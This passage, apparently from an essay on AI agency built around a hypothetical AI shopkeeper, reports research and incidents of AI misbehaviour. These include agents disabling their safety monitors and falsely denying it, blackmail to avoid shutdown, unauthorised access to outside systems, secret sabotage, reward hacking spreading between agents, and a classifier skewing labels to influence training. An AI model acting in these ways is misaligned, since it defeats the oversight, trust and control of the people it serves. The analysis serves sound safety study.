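In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure too, because a model may be wrong about a user's guilt and can't take back such a message. They would have preferred the model to refuse further help. We need the stance-based criterion to distinguish the two runs, since both involve the same tools and files but only one serves the founder's goal.

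Asymmetry matters because it determines how far harm can reach. The shopkeeper can only suggest fixing prices with a competitor in setup A, but it can write to the competitor in setup B. Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case in which an AI agent submitted code to a software project and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. If the agent had been unable to publish, it could only have complained. Feedback makes a harmful plan more effective. For example, a shopkeeper that sees competitors' prices will notice when one of them breaks a price-fixing agreement.

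### Resisting correction

A thermostat runs the heater longer when a window is open, but it doesn't resist someone turning its dial. A feedback loop corrects deviations from its target, but the target is normally outside the loop. So if the shopkeeper meets the feedback criterion, we should expect it to work around obstacles, but not necessarily to resist a new target. If the operator changes the target from 40 to 60, it will just order more.

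Corrections can look like obstacles, though. Suppose the shop is short of cash, so the operator limits each order to 4 items. With stock at 28, the shopkeeper can still reach 40 by placing three orders of 4. It would then be treating the limit like a lost delivery, and the shop would still be short of cash.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told the user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled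 their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not decided whether to attribute the behavior to overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade monitoring.

We would expect an overzealous agent to weaken a monitor only when the monitor seems to be in the way of its task. An agent that wants to avoid monitoring should weaken one even when this doesn't help with the task, especially before doing something forbidden. The false denial fits the second explanation better, although the agent may just have reported its work badly. OpenAI could test this by giving agents tasks that are equally easy with the monitor on or off.

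Sometimes the problem may just be memory. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. In setup C, the shopkeeper could break a spending limit because its notes never included the limit.

Resistance to being replaced is more worrying. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the study that the 2026 experiments follow up, Lynch and others found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The model had access to a simulated company's email, where it learned that an executive was about to shut it down. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* tested smaller models in the same scenario. Gemma 3 12B used blackmail 28 percent of the time and Ministral 8B 18 percent, but the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 3 percent. Three models never used it. Adding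 three permissive lines to the prompt, including an instruction to use personal information to achieve its goals, raised the rates to 61 percent for Gemma and 68 percent for Ministral.

Such a model needs only a goal and some planning to find a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no self to preserve, as an enactivist could object. A shopkeeper told to keep a shop profitable can work out that it won't be able to do this once it is switched off. Strict normativity would become relevant if many shopkeepers had to pay for their own servers, because the ones that avoided being shut down would outlast the others, regardless of their prompts.

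### The reply that it was only role-play

Some critics of the blackmail experiments say the scenarios are too contrived to tell us much. Almost every detail makes blackmail tempting, and the critics suggest that a network trained to continue text may recognise a story in which blackmail comes next and play the part of the cornered AI.

This may be a good explanation of why models blackmail, but it isn't very reassuring. If a model takes on whatever role the context suggests, the wrong context can lead it into a dangerous one. A model's actions can also have real effects when it has good reason to think it is in a fiction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration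 error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, so such cases seem to be rare.

These four incidents don't show what the models would have done if they had known the systems were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a different test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

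If role-play is the whole explanation, harmful behaviour should become less common when models take a situation to be real. Lynch and colleagues have a little evidence on this from a scenario in which a model works on an AI research project to which it has objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test (58 percent) and in 4 of the other 8 (50 percent). With so few runs, that difference is too small to mean much, and a model can also suspect a test without writing so. Ten of the other models never secretly sabotaged the project in 200 runs combined, so the scenario alone doesn't produce the behaviour.

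### What recurs, and what carries it

The main use of the individuality condition in judging safety is to help locate the cause of a behaviour. A bacterium meets the condition because the same organism persists and acts, so we know where to look. The shopkeeper fails it because its weights, prompt, notes and conversations persist separately. Any of them could cause bad behaviour, so replacing the character might not remove the behaviour.

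| What carries the behaviour | Where it would recur | What would probably remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | In other characters that the model voices | Retraining, or a different model |
| System prompt | In every conversation in the shop | Rewriting the prompt |
| Notes | On later mornings in setup C | Correcting the notes |
| One conversation | Later in that conversation | Starting a new one |
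| A record shared with other agents | In agents that read it | Deleting the entry |

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) compared several of these features in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. They had instructions to report such problems and not to tailor their code to the tests. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Of those who saw a shared record of a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

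Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 percent of agents cheated on the new problem if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The gap shrank from 38 points to 7 with the same weights, so most of the effect came from the conversation rather than the notes. The shopkeeper's notes could still be harmful, since it might write down a trick that worked, such as promising refunds and not sending them.

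Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Catching the cheats didn't stop the copying. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had labelled the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record already said it had been accepted.

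Vaid ran most of these experiments on one OpenAI model, always with programming problems, and usually planted the first cheat. The results also depend on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even so, a clean record for one shopkeeper working alone is weak evidence about how ten shopkeepers would behave if they read each other's notes.

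### Where the goals lie

Knowing what produces a behaviour does not settle whose goal it serves. Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant character is the source of all goal-directed behaviour in an AI assistant. If it is, developers can make the system safe by giving the Assistant good intentions. They describe "operating system", "router" and "shoggoth" views that differ on this question, and also raise the possibility that another persona plays the Assistant.

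| View | Where the goals lie | Is it enough to align the character? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | In the characters, which the model only simulates | Mostly, apart from faults in the simulation |
| Router | In the characters, and in a simple mechanism that switches between them | No, because the switching can serve an aim that no character has |
| Shoggoth | In the model, which plays characters for its own reasons | No, because it could override the character or drop it |
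| Unfaithful actor | In another human-like persona that plays the Assistant | No, because the actor can distort the part |

The router view allows for a kind of deception that is easy to miss. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to voice a character who lies, or it might normally voice Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone asks about those games. In the second case, the system misleads its users, but an auditor looking for a dishonest character wouldn't find one, because Bob doesn't know about the games and Alice never gets the question.

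Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters to explain most behaviour. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the model already has, and reusing a character is a simpler way to fit the training data than developing new goals. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But they expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training, and the second could weaken if models learn tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

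When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of some instructions for making a biological weapon, outside any dialogue, it always changed the subject. This doesn't settle whether the shoggoth view or the operating system view is right, because both can explain it. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences, while on the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have carried over into other text.

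An experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows how to look for an unstated goal without first deciding who has it. Models classified 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When one sentence in the prompt said that transcripts with this label would serve as negative examples in training, to discourage such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. When the sentence instead said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be the negative examples, the error rate on the same transcripts, with the same correct label, fell to 16.7 percent.

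This is close to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, in which we change what an action leads to and see whether the action changes. The classifier's labels did change, so they depended partly on their expected effect on future models, a goal nobody had given it. Similarly, an operator who writes a prompt about thrift and courtesy can't assume that only those goals will influence the shopkeeper. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the lower figures for other companies' models, such as 11.1 percent for GPT-5.5, don't show that those models are more reliable in general.

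They also reduced the problem without finding out where the goal is located. A stricter definition of the labels cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, mostly because the model gave no label instead, which they consider acceptable.

An operator can use the same approach by changing one part of the shop at a time. Suppose the operator runs a simulated shop 100 times for each combination of two models and two prompts, and counts the runs in which the shopkeeper fixes prices:

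| | Prompt demands profit at any cost | Prompt demands profit within the law |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 34 |
| Model Y | 9 | 3 |

Changing the model prevents 31 cases with either prompt, while changing the prompt prevents only 6 with either model, so the operator should change the model first. Doing so wouldn't show whether the goal belongs to the Assistant or to something beneath it, because both change with the model, but the operator doesn't need to know that to make the shop safer.

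### Low ability and good intentions

A shop with no price-fixing might have an honest shopkeeper, or one that hasn't found its competitors' email addresses. We can separate the two with a simple product:

risk of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose one system attempts something harmful in 1 in 100 runs and succeeds in 1 in 1,000 attempts. Another attempts it in 1 in 10,000 runs and succeeds in 1 in 10 attempts. Each causes harm once in 100,000 runs. If an upgrade then lets half of all attempts succeed, the first system causes harm once in 200 runs and the second once in 20,000.

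Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately for several such claims: that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

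The claim about covert abilities could be wrong even if the claim about hidden misalignment is right, and vice versa. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Low risk that depends on limited ability may disappear with the next model, and so may low scores for planning or efficacy in an agency profile. In setup A, the shopkeeper can't send a price-fixing email, which is a good reason to think it won't fix prices by itself there. To learn whether it would in setup B, the operator has to give it a working email tool in a simulation and see what it writes.

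### Tying oversight to particular dimensions

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes that regulators measure and limit agency directly. It uses three dimensions:

- **preference rigidity**, which is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks
- **independent operation**, which is how far it can proceed without asking people
- **goal persistence**, which is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail

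Regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a fixed level of agency. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

The proposal would measure each dimension with probes that read the network's internal activity, and control it with "agency sliders" that change the activity as the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is a direction that researchers have learned to associate with the dimension, and α is how far to push h along v. A second probe measures the result, and a controller adjusts α until the measurement matches the chosen setting, between −1 and 1. The method still needs testing, but one advantage is that internal activity would be harder for a model to fake than answers.

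Even if the sliders worked, the dimensions might be too coarse. Goal persistence covers both reordering after a lost delivery and splitting an order to get round the operator's limit. Turning it down would reduce both, and a shopkeeper that gives up easily isn't much use. We want the shopkeeper to persist against bad luck but not against the operator, which depends on whether it can tell the two apart. Preference rigidity has a similar problem. A model with low rigidity would be easier to correct, but it might also have been easier for the dishonest founder to use.

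Limits on efficacy are less subtle and easier to check. An operator can see from the list of tools whether the shopkeeper can email competitors or spend more than $100 without approval. These limits also work regardless of whether the goals lie in the shopkeeper, the Assistant or the underlying model. However, the operator has to approve more actions by hand, and the shopkeeper may find a route that the list doesn't cover.

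Dung suggests, more tentatively, that his five dimensions could help explain when AI systems would seek power and whether this threatens humanity. Money, information and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. An AI shopkeeper that plans far enough ahead could ask for a higher credit limit to be sure of keeping 40 items in stock. This takes a goal, planning, and enough efficacy to get what it asks for. A chess program plans well but can't acquire anything, and a factory robot has large physical effects but no use for money. A regulator worried about power-seeking should therefore limit the combination of these dimensions, which an average score wouldn't show.

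A more drastic option is "Scientist AI", a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others to build systems that explain the world from observations but don't act in it. The shopkeeper in setup A already has much of this safety because it can't place orders. But people can still act on what it tells them, so its safety depends partly on what they think they are talking to.

### When people misjudge what they are talking to

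Some critics think that AI characters' own goals are, for now, less dangerous than people's tendency to see agents where there are none. People made this mistake even with ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Birch's argument that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion raises the same worry about current models. Someone who believes the shopkeeper character knows and cares about her may follow advice she would have checked if it had come from a website, or tell it things she would not have typed into a form.

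Misplaced attribution of agency can also shift responsibility, as Timaite and Castelle warn. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the passenger brought a claim before a Canadian tribunal. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, shows how easily a useful prediction can turn into blame. It argues that the transcripts of the blackmail experiments leave little doubt that the models acted with a guilty mind. By this it doesn't mean that they have "true" intentions, only that we understand their behaviour best by considering the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates. That is a reasonable use of the intentional stance. But courts also punish people for acting with a guilty mind, and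 successful predictions don't show that a model can be held responsible for what it did. An operator who accepts the predictions could use the legal phrase to blame the model and avoid paying for the damage.

Another problem is that people may try to fix the wrong thing. If the shopkeeper breaks a promise, they may naturally ask it why and accept its apology. The explanation is only more text in the shopkeeper's voice, and such reports can be unreliable, as when the agent at OpenAI denied removing its monitor. The apology has no effect on the next conversation unless it is recorded in the notes.

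In setup A, the critics are probably right that misattribution is the more immediate danger, because the shopkeeper affects the shop only through people who trust it. In setups B and C, however, a competitor can act on a price-fixing email from the shopkeeper without having any opinion about who or what sent it. Denying agency is also risky in those setups, since an operator who is sure that the shopkeeper is only playing a part may not read its emails.

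The operator can reduce both dangers without deciding whether the shopkeeper is an agent. It can guard against harmful orders by setting spending limits and having a person read the emails. Customers also need to know which company runs the shop and how to reach someone there, because the shopkeeper can apologise for a refused refund but can't change the money-saving instruction in its prompt.
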